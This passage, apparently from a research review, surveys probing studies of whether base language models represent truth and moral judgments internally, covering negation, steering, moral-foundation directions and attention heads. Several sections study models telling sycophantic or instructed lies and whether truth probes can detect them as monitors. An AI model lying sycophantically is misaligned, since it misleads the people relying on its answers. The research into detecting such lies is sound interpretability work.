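Another version of the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whom everyone agrees with, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion regardless of the review. In T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, the effect was as clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues note that, instead of tracking an opinion, the probes may have detected whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the word at the end of the prompt.

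A third experiment avoids this problem because the prompt doesn't state Alice's opinion on the final question. The task was to name the topic of a text, and in the worked examples Alice always gave the wrong topic for texts about companies because she "doesn't like capitalism". On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would give, though they did well on other topics. The simpler methods mostly gave the right answer.

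The hidden states in these experiments still contained the right answer. When Farquhar and colleagues plotted those from the first two, the reviews split by added word or by Alice's opinion, and then by sentiment within each cluster. The results are therefore evidence against finding truth by its salience, but not much evidence about whether the model represents it. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes the related point that normalization removes the most salient difference within the pairs, but the next most salient one may not be knowledge.

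Farquhar and colleagues also used questions that invite common misconceptions, this time without adding a distraction. With a plain prompt, CCS and the simpler methods did poorly on Chinchilla, and true and false answers did not form clear clusters. The methods did better when the prompt included instructions to interpret literally and research carefully, whether or not it attributed the answers to a professor. This is some evidence against the idea that the model has one fixed judgment, because such instructions shouldn't change that judgment. It fits the simulation view better, though the instructions may have caused the model to evaluate claims that it would otherwise have processed without evaluating.

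### When the true sentence is the unlikely one

A probe trained on labeled statements may still detect something that only correlates with truth. For a base model, the most important such correlate is how likely the text is. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested this possibility directly on Meta's LLaMA-2 base models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using simple sentences about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means and which of two numbers is larger.

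Negated sentences help distinguish truth from likelihood because the likely ones are often false. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model's most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false. Across the negated sentences about cities, truth had a correlation of −0.63 with the log-probability the model gave the sentence. For negated Spanish translations, the correlation was −0.89. Without "not", the correlations were +0.85 and +0.95. A probe that detected only likelihood would therefore misclassify many negated sentences.

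Marks and Tegmark trained a probe to tell likely text from unlikely text, using text that made no factual claims and ended in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely. They then tested whether it could tell true sentences from false ones. It did well on plain Spanish translations, where likely sentences are usually true, and worse than chance on datasets where likely sentences are usually false. Probes trained on true and false sentences generalized much better. In the two larger models, a probe trained only on comparisons of numbers classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly. These results are strong evidence against the simplest version of the probability view, in which the model's evaluation of a sentence is just the probability it gives that sentence.

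Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model used the information. Their prompt gave two sentences marked TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then replaced some of the model's hidden states with those from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Replacing the states at the end of the sentence, including the one at the period, moved the verdict toward TRUE. These states come after the whole claim and before the verdict, so they could well contain a judgment of the claim.

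In a steering experiment, they added a truth direction at these positions and measured how much of the usual gap between verdicts on true and false sentences it closed. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model called false sentences TRUE as confidently as true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they took the difference between average hidden states for true and false city sentences, including negated ones. Adding this direction to false sentences scored 0.85, and subtracting it from true sentences scored 0.97. A direction from logistic regression, a standard way to fit a linear probe, scored only 0.33 when added and 0.52 when subtracted, although it classified the sentences about equally well.

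This result is less conclusive than it seems, because the direction for likely text scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the same experiment, which surprised Marks and Tegmark. The test could not clearly distinguish a direction for truth from one for likelihood, since it used Spanish translations without "not", where truth and likelihood almost coincide. Running the same experiment on negated sentences would have been more informative.

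*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for why a model that only predicts text would learn to mark sentences as true or false. False statements tend to appear near other false statements, and true ones near true ones. If a passage has just placed Paris in Italy, a good predictor should be less sure that it will place Tokyo in Japan. To make that adjustment, the model has to compare the first claim with what it has learned from other text.

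Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer toy model on text with this property. The model memorized individual facts within a few steps. It took much longer to learn to separate true from false statements along a direction, and its predictions then improved. Pretrained models showed a pattern consistent with this. The explanation fits both the elicitation and simulation views, because the model does judge the claim, but the judgment is useful as evidence of what kind of source produced the text.

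### How negation breaks a probe

Marks and Tegmark chose negated sentences partly because earlier probes had failed on them. Levinstein and Herrmann had trained small neural networks as probes on LLaMA 30b, a base model, using true and false sentences about animals, cities, companies and other subjects. The probes were 81% to 83% accurate, depending on the layer, on scientific facts, a subject they had not trained on. Their accuracy fell to between 37% and 41% on negated sentences of the same kind, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

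A probe that had lost the signal would score about 50%. These probes scored below that, so they were detecting something whose relation to truth reverses when "not" is added. One candidate is how closely the words in a sentence are associated, since "earth", "orbit" and "sun" go together with or without "not". Levinstein and Herrmann then trained new probes on all the plain sentences, including the scientific facts, plus 550 negated sentences about companies. Accuracy on negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%.

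Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with two directions. One, t_G, is general and separates true from false in any sentence. The other, t_P, depends on polarity, meaning whether the sentence is affirmative or negated, and it reverses under negation. In simplified form, the hidden state of a sentence is

h = m + τ(t_G + s · t_P),

where m is an average, τ is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and s is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one.

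A probe trained on affirmative sentences will learn roughly the direction t_G + t_P. In negated sentences, however, true and false differ along t_G − t_P. How well the probe transfers depends on the dot product of the two directions:

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖².

If the general direction is longer than the polarity direction, the probe also works on negated sentences. If the two have the same length, the probe does no better than chance on negated sentences. If the polarity direction is longer, the probe labels true negated sentences as false and false ones as true.

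The remedy is to train on both affirmative and negated sentences, labeled for truth and polarity, and to keep only t_G. According to a forum summary of *Truth is Universal*, the resulting classifier was 94% accurate on simple statements and detected 95% of lies that an instruction-tuned model told in realistic scenarios, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS. Most of the models were post-trained, but the two directions also appeared in the base version of LLaMA3-8B. A reader asked whether t_G is a basic feature of the model or a mixture of features that might fail on other text, such as French. Bürger replied that they could not rule out a mixture and that many more tests were needed.

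The balance between the two directions changes with depth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using simple sentences about cities. From layer 4 onward, the probes were almost perfect on new sentences of the same kind. But on negated sentences, the probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they almost always ranked false sentences above true ones. Probes in the middle layers generalized well to negated sentences.

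This is roughly what the formula predicts. At layer 7, the polarity direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%. After that, the general direction accounted for more than the polarity direction. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-part structure is a temporary stage in the computation and that the model computes truth itself only later.

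They tested only instruction-tuned models, but Marks and Tegmark had seen something similar in the 13-billion-parameter base model. The directions for plain and negated city sentences were opposite in its early layers, then became perpendicular, and finally aligned. Model size also mattered, since the directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" were opposite in the 13-billion-parameter model but aligned in the 70-billion-parameter one.

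However, depth can't be the whole explanation. Levinstein and Herrmann took hidden states from layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model, well past the point where the general direction should dominate, and their probes still did worse than chance. They used an older model and more flexible probes than the later studies. They also read the last word of the sentence, where the later studies read the period, though this choice made little difference in early trials. Nobody seems to have tested which of these differences explains the conflict.

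### Claims the model has to work out

The sentences so far require the model to recall a fact and perhaps to reverse it. Poulis and colleagues also tested claims that take several steps to check. One set stated how many cities in a list are in a given country, and another gave sums such as (37 + 15) − 4 = 48. Probes did no worse on two-city claims than on simple facts, probably because the model can check each city separately. On five-city claims, a probe trained on such claims reached an AUROC of 0.82, while one trained on two-city claims reached 0.57. Probes trained on sums with two operations stayed below 0.65 on sums with three.

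A probe can find a judgment only if the model has made one. Each hidden state contains what the model computed while reading up to that token, and a count or a long sum may take more computation than that. Burns and colleagues had listed this as a limit of CCS, which requires that the model can evaluate the claim and actually does so. Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that the harder claims were also longer, so length may account for some of the decline.

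When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact, the truth direction was almost perpendicular to the one they had found without the question. Other wordings of the question gave similar directions, so the change probably didn't depend on one phrase. The question also helped some probes transfer. A probe trained on sums with two operations did poorly on facts about cities without the question, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with it.

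The instruction-tuned model may therefore represent correctness differently when it is asked whether a sentence is correct than when it only processes the sentence. Poulis and colleagues chose instruction-tuned models because they are more likely to follow an instruction to evaluate. A base model might respond less to the question, or might treat it as a sign that the text is a quiz.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

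Truth may also vary with the subject. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, distinguished five kinds:

- definitional: a triangle has three sides
- empirical: water boils at 100°C at sea level
- logical: if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C
- fictional: Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor
- ethical: it was not wrong to tell the jury the correct information

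Google's Gemini 3 Pro generated the examples for the first four, and the researchers filtered them by hand. The ethical examples came from an existing set of labeled descriptions of conduct. Each example ended with "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong", so the probe classified a sentence about the act. The test therefore doesn't show whether the model has a separate direction for wrongness.

The main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model. Probes trained on any one of the five kinds transferred well to the others, including to and from ethical truth. This counts against the idea that the probes had only learned to recognize facts from reference works, since the claim about Frodo, for example, is true only within a story. However, the probes could be detecting whether a sentence is the standard thing to say on its subject. Examples of all five kinds have standard answers,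 even the ethical ones, which describe conduct that people generally agree about.

Two other datasets were much harder. For sycophantic lying, Ying and colleagues asked the model science questions, then asked them again with a note that a supposed expert preferred a particular answer. They collected the cases in which the model switched to the expert's answer, which happened only 8.5% of the time. They paired each switch with a case in which the expert had preferred the model's original answer and the model had kept it.

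The other dataset, expectation-inverted lying, begins with the request "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". A true statement then goes against what the user expects, so Ying and colleagues count it as a lie. They wanted to separate literal truth from doing what the user expects. A probe for literal truth should rank these examples backwards, with an AUROC near 0, while a probe for meeting expectations should score near 1.

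Probes trained on ordinary truth scored about 0.55 on both kinds of lying, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. On the inverted examples, they evidently tracked neither literal truth nor the user's expectations. A probe trained on the inverted examples scored about 0.28 on ordinary truth, far enough below 0.5 to suggest that it had partly learned literal truth with the labels reversed.

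Ying and colleagues found that the angle between two probes predicts how well one works on the other's data, provided the angle is measured in the right way. If w_A is a probe trained on one domain, w_B is a probe trained on the test domain, and Σ is the covariance of the test data, the similarity is

w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B).

Across pairs of datasets, this measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer, while the ordinary cosine of the angle explained 56%. The ordinary cosine weights all 8,192 dimensions equally, although the hidden states vary appreciably along fewer than 100.

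The high figure is less surprising because the formula equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The second probe was trained on that domain and is nearly perfect there, so a probe whose scores closely match its scores will also do well. The formula needs both data and a trained probe from the new domain, so researchers can't use it to predict that a truth probe will fail on a new kind of lie. It does show that probes with nearly perpendicular truth directions, which some earlier studies had reported, may still classify most sentences the same way.

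A probe trained on all the domains at once did well on all of them, including both kinds of lying. Ying and colleagues removed its direction from the hidden states, trained another joint probe on what was left, and repeated this several times. Each of the first five directions classified every domain well. After removing these and other shared directions, they still found directions that worked in one domain and were close to chance elsewhere. They conclude that truth directions form a spectrum from fully general to domain-specific.

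It is less clear that the model uses the general directions. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along both types of direction while it answered factual questions, and measured the ratio of the probability of the correct answer to the probability of a wrong answer of the same type. Steering along specific directions raised the log of this ratio by 0.05 on average, about a 5% improvement in the odds. Steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, but their signs are what one would expect if the joint probe merely adds up several specific judgments. A general truth direction could then be a product of the probe's training, useful for monitoring even if the model never combines the judgments.

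Ying and colleagues compared Llama chat models with their base versions. In the base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained on the four non-ethical kinds of truth scored 0.74 at detecting sycophantic lying. In the chat versions, they scored only 0.59 and 0.62. In Alibaba's Qwen models, the difference appeared only when the probes were trained with a stronger penalty on large weights. Post-training seems to move sycophantic answers away from other falsehoods in the hidden states. Ying and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, though the comparison doesn't show that it causes the behavior. Testing a truth probe only on a chat model may therefore give the wrong impression of the base model. Here, it would lead researchers to underestimate how well the probe detects sycophantic lying in the base model.

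### Which of the four tests truth passes in a base model

Probes can detect whether simple factual statements are true from a base model's activations. Probes trained on labeled statements work on new topics in LLaMA-2, and the general truth direction also appears in the base version of LLaMA3-8B. For counting and multi-step arithmetic, the evidence is mostly discouraging and comes from instruction-tuned models.

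The evidence that base models use the truth direction is weaker. Steering along it changes LLaMA-2's verdicts, but so does steering along a direction that tracks only how likely text is, and the two could not be distinguished with the sentences in that experiment. None of these experiments tested whether the truth direction affects what a base model writes in a forum post or an encyclopedia entry.

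Whether truth passes the disagreement test depends on which output it is compared with. The internal reading clearly differs from the probability of a sentence, as the negated sentences show, so a base model represents truth separately from at least one part of its generative behavior. A gap between the reading and the model's verdict is harder to establish. On GPT-J, a probe trained on labeled examples was right 78.1% of the time and the verdict 56.0%, but some of this gap may come from the labels. The gap would matter most in a model that gives false answers while representing the truth internally, but probes did much worse on the post-trained models that Cooney studied, which had learned to answer falsely.

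Likelihood can't explain the results on negated sentences, but common belief, the most troublesome correlate of truth, hasn't been ruled out. Marks and Tegmark say that their simple, uncontroversial sentences can't separate "true" from "commonly believed", so a direction for common belief would have passed all of their experiments. The closest thing to a test on misconceptions in a base model used unsupervised probes on Chinchilla, and the result depended on the prompt. Those probes may have missed a weaker truth direction. A much fairer test would train a labeled probe on settled facts and then test it on popular errors, with the same claim coming from different speakers.

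## Whether base models represent right, wrong and harm

Researchers can check a moral probe only against people's opinions, not against facts about the world as they can with a truth probe. In 2022, Schramowski and colleagues reported a "moral direction" in the sentence vectors of BERT, an early model that learned by filling gaps in text. Actions ranged along it from those people condemn to those people approve of. The researchers found it with principal component analysis, which picks out the direction along which a set of vectors varies most.

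Researchers at the nonprofit FAR AI later tried something similar with an OpenAI model that turns text into vectors. They used the utilitarianism test from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgments. The task is to pick which of two scenarios is more pleasant for the person in it. The first principal component alone scored 73.7%, while a large version of BERT trained on the test's own examples scored 74.6%. But judging what is pleasant is different from judging what is right, and neither model is a base model.

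### Moral foundations as directions

Two recent studies of base models take their categories from Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that people's moral judgments draw on several distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (roughly, purity), with liberty added later. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for the first five in seven base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and in the instruction-tuned version of each.

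The researchers used about 200 one-sentence scenarios for each moral foundation, such as a girl laughing when another student forgets her lines in a play. As a control, they used scenarios that break only a social convention. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini wrote most of the scenarios, using an established set as a pattern, and human experts reviewed them. To get a direction for care, the researchers subtracted the average hidden state of the convention scenarios from that of the care scenarios.

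They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labeled by foundation. In every base model, posts about a foundation scored modestly higher on its direction than the comparison posts did. The best base model, Qwen2.5-7B, had an average AUROC of 0.66, and the median AUROC for loyalty across the base models was 0.56. These figures somewhat overstate the separation because they come from whichever layer separated the posts best. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the directions pointed the wrong way in a third of the layers.

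The labels also record which concern a post raises, not whether the conduct in it is right. A post that defends an act of cruelty and a post that denounces it are both about care, so a model could do well on this test without judging the conduct.

The base models already had these directions, and post-training changed them. It made care much easier to detect in Llama-3.1-8B and sanctity easier to detect in Mistral-7B, but it made all five moral foundations harder to detect in Qwen2.5-7B. In Llama-3.1-70B, little changed except that the share of layers where the directions pointed the wrong way fell from 25% to 3%.

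Yu and colleagues then steered along each direction while the model rated items on a moral foundations questionnaire from 1 to 5. They computed the average rating from the model's next-token probabilities. The strongest push was 20% of the hidden state's usual length. At the layer where steering worked best, the rating rose roughly in proportion to the push in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. The effect was often small in base models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the reported slope implies that the strongest push raised the rating by about 0.08 points in the base version and 0.28 points in the tuned one. Tuning instead made the Qwen models two to four times harder to steer.

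The researchers also steered with the ten autoencoder features closest to each direction, and this had a larger effect than steering with the direction itself in 17 of 20 cases. It is less clear what these features detect. GPT-5.1 named them from the texts that activated them most, and people checked the names. In the tuned Llama-3.1-8B, one "authority" feature responds to polite, expert-sounding answers, and one "fairness" feature responds to discussions of how strong the evidence in a study is.

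Steering also affected answers to other questionnaires. Steering models from authority toward care shifted their answers about personal values as psychologists would predict in 76% of cases, but answers to a question about political views shifted as predicted in only 4 of the 14 models. Results varied widely among the base models, from Mistral-7B, which matched none of the predictions about values and politics, to the three Qwen2.5 models, which matched all of them.

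Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, compared how three base models from the research institute Ai2 represent six moral foundations. For each foundation, a probe learned a direction that separates moral sentences from matched neutral ones. The cosines between these directions would be near 1 if a model had only a general detector of moral content, and near 0 if the foundations had nothing in common. The average was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a set of non-moral concepts probed in the same way. The foundations therefore have distinct directions that share a component, and this arrangement appeared early in pretraining. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the shared component could be emotional charge.

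Further probes learned to distinguish moral dilemmas from neutral sentences. In one dilemma, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours more agony. The direction for each kind of dilemma overlapped with the directions for its two moral foundations, but most of it was not shared with them. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents the tension between the foundations and not a judgment that resolves it. The evidence does not show that such a judgment is absent, because a probe that separates dilemmas from neutral text could not have detected one.

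The two studies found different groupings of the foundations. Care and sanctity formed the most consistent pair in the Ai2 models, but sanctity was separate from the other foundations in 12 of the 14 models that Yu and colleagues tested. This may be because one study used breaches of convention as control sentences and the other used neutral text. Neither study found the grouping that the theory predicts, with care and fairness in one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity in the other, although the test on the Ai2 models was too weak to rule it out.

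### Moral content, any norm, or the word "morally"

A model might detect that a text is about cruelty and still evaluate cruelty with the same components it uses for bad manners. Liga and colleagues designed an experiment to test this. They begin with prompts like "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which earlier studies had used to find "moral" components. Such a prompt has a moral subject, calls for a judgment of conduct, and contains the word "morally", so a component that changes the model's answer could be responding to any of these.

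To separate the three readings, they wrote pairs of short phrases in which one version is better than the other by some standard. The two versions differ by only one to three tokens. They kept 227 pairs:

| Standard | Better version | Change in the worse version | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | Comforting a crying child at the playground | "Mocking" | 80 |
| Prudence | Inspecting the tent before the first camping trip | "Forgetting" | 37 |
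| Etiquette | Greeting the host when you arrive at a party | "Avoiding" | 22 |
| Taste | Trimming the hedges in front of a historic mansion | "Hacking" | 24 |
| Evidence | Verifying a surprising statistic before citing it | "Trusting" | 24 |
| None (descriptive) | The harvest after a season of steady rain | "severe drought" | 40 |

Five annotators rated the pairs without knowing which group each belonged to. A pair stayed in only if at least four agreed on which version was better and on whether the standard was moral, some other norm or neither. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average moral rating was 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the pairs about other norms.

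Each phrase appeared in two prompts. Both began with a sentence that describes a sunny day as good and another that describes a flat tire as bad, to encourage an evaluative answer. The phrase came next, followed by "is morally" in one prompt and just "is" in the other. The score S is the total probability of 14 positive next words, such as "right" and "good", minus that of 14 negative ones, such as "wrong" and "bad".

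Take the crying child, with invented numbers. Suppose a model gives comforting a score of 0.5 and mocking a score of −0.3, which makes a gap of 0.8. The researchers run the mocking prompt again, but they copy in the output of one attention head from the comforting run. If the score for mocking rises from −0.3 to −0.26, that head's effect is 0.04. They repeat this for every head, one at a time, and divide the size of each effect by the total:

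share of head h = |effect of h| / Σ_k |effect of k|.

If the effects of all the heads add up to 1.6, this head's share is 2.5%.

The division matters because comparing moral pairs only with neutral ones would classify most heads as moral. In the base version of Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 heads had significantly larger effects on moral pairs, but most of the difference was unrelated to morality. The average effect was 2.25 times as large on moral pairs as on neutral pairs with a different ending and different answer words, but only 1.03 times as large as on pairs about other norms that also ended in "is morally".

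For each of 14 models, seven base and seven tuned, the researchers took the ten heads that had stood out most on an earlier set of moral pairs and measured them on the new pairs. They then divided the heads' average share on moral pairs by their average share on pairs about other norms. If the heads respond to moral content, this ratio should be well above 1 with or without the word "morally". If they respond to norms of any kind, it should be close to 1 either way. If they respond to the word itself, they should matter little when it is removed.

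### The same heads for every norm

The ratio across all the models was 1.00 with the word "morally" and 0.90 without it. Liga and colleagues had decided in advance to treat values from 0.8 to 1.25 as no meaningful difference, and both confidence intervals fall within that range. Without the word, the ten heads still had four to five times the share of ten random heads, which rules out the third reading. The heads seem to contribute about equally to judging a theft, a rude remark and a careless argument.

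To check whether the earlier search had picked the wrong heads, the researchers chose new heads using half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half. With the word present, these heads' share was 1.04 times as large on moral pairs as on pairs about other norms. For heads chosen using the pairs about other norms, the share was 1.01 times as large on those pairs as on moral ones, so neither set specialized in the kind of pair used to choose it.

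The gap also depends partly on these heads. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the ten original heads with their averages, the gap on moral pairs shrank by a median of 23% with the word and 18% without it. The gap on pairs about other norms shrank slightly more. Replacing the outputs of random sets of ten heads reduced the gap by about 1% on average.

The result also holds on text that the researchers did not write. They tested the models on 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, half describing acceptable acts (such as training a huge dog to shake hands) and half describing unacceptable ones (such as smothering a crying baby). Replacing the heads' output removed 37% to 39% of the average difference in score between the two groups, depending on the prompt, compared with 1% to 3% for random heads. This mostly weakened the verdicts and seldom reversed them, so the models still ranked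 the scenarios fairly well, with the median AUROC falling only from 0.90 to 0.86 in the prompt with "morally".

Some of these heads may help produce words like "good" and "wrong" rather than judge what is good or wrong. Liga and colleagues tested this by labeling the two versions in each pair A and B and having the model choose one, so that neither the prompt nor the answer contained an evaluative word. Removing the heads reduced the preference for the better version by a median of 24% on moral pairs, but this reduction was larger than that from removing any of the random sets of heads in only 6 of the 14 models. The other models may choose the better option through a different mechanism.

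The heads are also involved when no one's conduct is being judged. The researchers wrote another 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the heads had the same share on these pairs as on pairs about non-moral norms, and a share about a fifth smaller on descriptive pairs about things, such as a harvest. With the word, their share on the pairs about fortune was halfway between their shares on the other two kinds. Language models, not the annotators, checked the labels of the 58 pairs, so this result is a little less secure.

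The researchers also computed a direction from only the pairs about non-moral norms, by subtracting the average hidden state of the worse versions from that of the better ones. Adding this single direction to the hidden state made the verdicts on moral, non-moral and descriptive phrases more favorable in all 14 models.

The elicitation view predicted that the model would represent "wrong" as a separate concept. In these experiments, the representation was closer to a general scale from good to bad. The probability view would suggest such a scale, although a shared scale for verdicts differs from the probability of the text. The scale might still be useful as a reward, but the reward could easily mix up cruelty, clumsiness and bad luck, because the model places all of them on the same scale.

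### What is specific to morality

The models distinguish moral matters from others. When a prompt ended in "is a matter of", each of the 14 models gave the highest probability to the annotators' chosen standard in 81% to 92% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing among the five standards. A probe could also identify the standard from the output of the ten heads with 83% accuracy. It did equally well on the output of ten random heads, so the information is widespread, and a probe's success on a component is little evidence of what that component does.

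The information has a small effect on the verdict. In the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, the researchers found the direction associated with words like "morality" and removed it from the hidden state or replaced it with the direction for another standard. In seven of the eight models, this reduced the gap on moral pairs by 2% to 11% and the gaps on other pairs by less or not at all. In four Llama models, removing a few hundred neurons chosen to separate moral pairs from the others had a similarly small effect.

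Topic could explain some of this, since moral pairs mention stealing and strangers more often than pairs about hedges do. The researchers therefore wrote 23 sets of "twins" that differ only in who bears the consequences, such as driving off with your child's seatbelt unfastened or with your own unfastened. A probe trained on the main pairs identified the moral twin 90% of the time, so the hidden state tracks the standard and not just the topic. However, removing the neurons weakened the verdicts on both twins about equally in most models. Those neurons seem to respond more to the danger of an unfastened seatbelt than to the wrong of endangering someone else.

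Autoencoder features gave the most misleading results, because the ones that look moral mostly respond to the word "morally". In each of 14 sets of features, those that had seemed to separate moral prompts from neutral ones responded to descriptive phrases ending in "is morally" 70% to 99% as strongly as to moral phrases. They barely responded to moral phrases without the word. They also responded to "ethically", and about half as strongly to "socially", but hardly at all when "Morally speaking" came at the start of the sentence. The autoencoders captured little of the difference between the two versions of a pair, so the models could have moral features that the autoencoders missed.

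### Base and tuned versions compared

Liga and colleagues tested each model before and after tuning, so their results can show whether the shared machinery comes from pretraining. The table gives the heads' share on moral pairs divided by their share on pairs about other norms. The average was calculated for this report from the individual ratios.

| Model | With "morally": base | With "morally": tuned | Without: base | Without: tuned |
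|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.07 | 1.13 | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.93 | 1.06 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.84 | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.22 | 1.03 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Geometric mean | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

Tuning does not make the heads noticeably more moral. Heads that matter in a base model also tend to matter in its tuned version, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.96 in six of the seven models and 0.78 in Qwen2.5-7B. The size of the effects changes more. On the earlier set of moral pairs, tuning reduced the total effect of all heads by almost half in Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-3B, but increased it by a fifth in Qwen2.5-14B.

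Base models therefore have the general machinery for evaluation, which is the strongest evidence in this area that pretraining alone produces something that works like a judgment. The tuned models received plain text without their usual chat format, so the comparison shows only how models complete sentences, not how the tuned models would judge the same conduct in a conversation.

### Harmful statements without labels

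All of these methods use labels to find the moral components. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, instead used contrast-consistent search, which looks, without labels, for a direction along which a claim and its denial get opposite scores. They applied it to pairs of harmful and safe statements, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". In one dataset, some pairs were rephrasings like this one and others differed by a negation. In a second, every pair differed by the word "not".

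As in the original method, each statement appears once with "Yes" and once with "No", which gives four texts per pair. The probe is trained without labels showing which statements are harmful. The researchers count the probe as correct if it accepts a safe statement or rejects a harmful one. People still had to decide which statements were harmful to build the pairs and measure accuracy.

They also wanted to know whether the scores for the two statements contradict each other. If p is the probe's score, their contradiction index is

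p(safe, Yes) · p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) · p(harmful, No).

Suppose the probe gives "Yes" a score of 0.92 after the safe statement and 0.14 after the harmful one, and the scores for "No" are 0.08 and 0.86. The index is then about 0.20. It would be 0 if "Yes" scored 1 after one statement and 0 after the other, and close to 1 if "Yes" scored close to 1 after both.

The probe did much better on larger models. It reached 75% accuracy in 28% of the layers of seven models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, but in only 1.6% of the layers of nine smaller models. Size may not be the only reason, because the larger models were recent Llama and Gemma models, while the smaller ones included much older designs, such as GPT-2 and models trained to fill in missing words.

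Even where the probe did well, its scores were not very decisive. In the larger models, the layers where it reached at least 75% accuracy had a median contradiction index of 0.41. A probe that scored every text 0.5 would have an index of 0.5. If the scores were symmetrical, an index of 0.41 would correspond to scores of about 0.71 for accepting the safe statement and 0.29 for accepting the harmful one.

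As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", and the index changed much more than it did between the two original datasets. This shows that the probe was sensitive to negation. It could not have classified the statements just by detecting "not", which appears in 53% of the harmful statements and 48% of the safe ones. But most of the harmful statements are also false, or at least socially unacceptable, so a probe for truth or social approval could separate them from the safe ones without representing harm.

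Accurate instructions for making a poison are harmful but not false, and the datasets do not test such cases. Requests for these instructions would be more informative. In chat models, researchers have found separate directions for the harmfulness of a request and for refusing it.

Tuned models had higher accuracy and lower contradiction than base models. But the larger tuned models included Llama Guard, which was trained specifically to flag harmful content, so part of the improvement may come from training on much the same task. The comparison suggests that tuning makes the distinction clearer, but it does not show how well an ordinary base model draws it.

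### Whose morality

A probe that detected common belief rather than truth would pass most tests of truth, and a moral probe could similarly be detecting common approval. Liga and colleagues needed pairs on which people agree, and their annotators agreed almost perfectly about which version was better. Yu and colleagues kept only Reddit posts with a single, confident label. These choices make the measurements cleaner, but they exclude the questions that divide people, on which any judgment by the model would differ from somebody's.

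The five annotators were all fluent in English, as the pairs required. Yu and colleagues cite evidence that training mainly on English text can tilt models toward the values of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. They included models from Chinese and Western developers but validated the directions only on English text. They say it is unclear how their results would carry over to other languages or moral theories.

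Chat models also helped define what counted as moral. GPT-5-mini wrote most of the scenarios behind the directions in one study, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the sentences for the Ai2 models. In a check, 39 participants, mostly doctoral students, rated GPT-5-mini's scenarios about as wrong as the originals. Researchers have therefore partly been searching base models for a chat assistant's idea of a moral violation, although this does not change what the base models learned. Moral labels that a base model produces without supervision would avoid this problem, but people would still have to judge their quality.

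On the simulation view, the judgments in these experiments are those of whatever kind of writer the prompt implies. Liga and colleagues' most frequently used prompts begin with someone who likes sunny days and dislikes flat tires, which suggests a fairly ordinary person. A harder test would place the same pairs in the memoirs of a proud swindler. If the model's answers changed but the internal scale still placed cheating at the bad end, that would be stronger evidence that the scale is the model's own rather than the implied writer's.

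## Whether the internal judgment can differ from what the model does

A model passes the disagreement test if a reading of its hidden states can differ from its output. The clearest cases come from chat models, because safety training teaches them to refuse harmful requests, and a model can refuse a request without judging it harmful. A chat model might refuse a harmless question about killing weeds, or comply with a dangerous request, while a reading of its hidden states classifies both correctly.

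### Harm and refusal

The chat format adds a few tokens after the user's last word to close the user's turn and open the model's reply. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole input. At both positions, the model has already read the full request.

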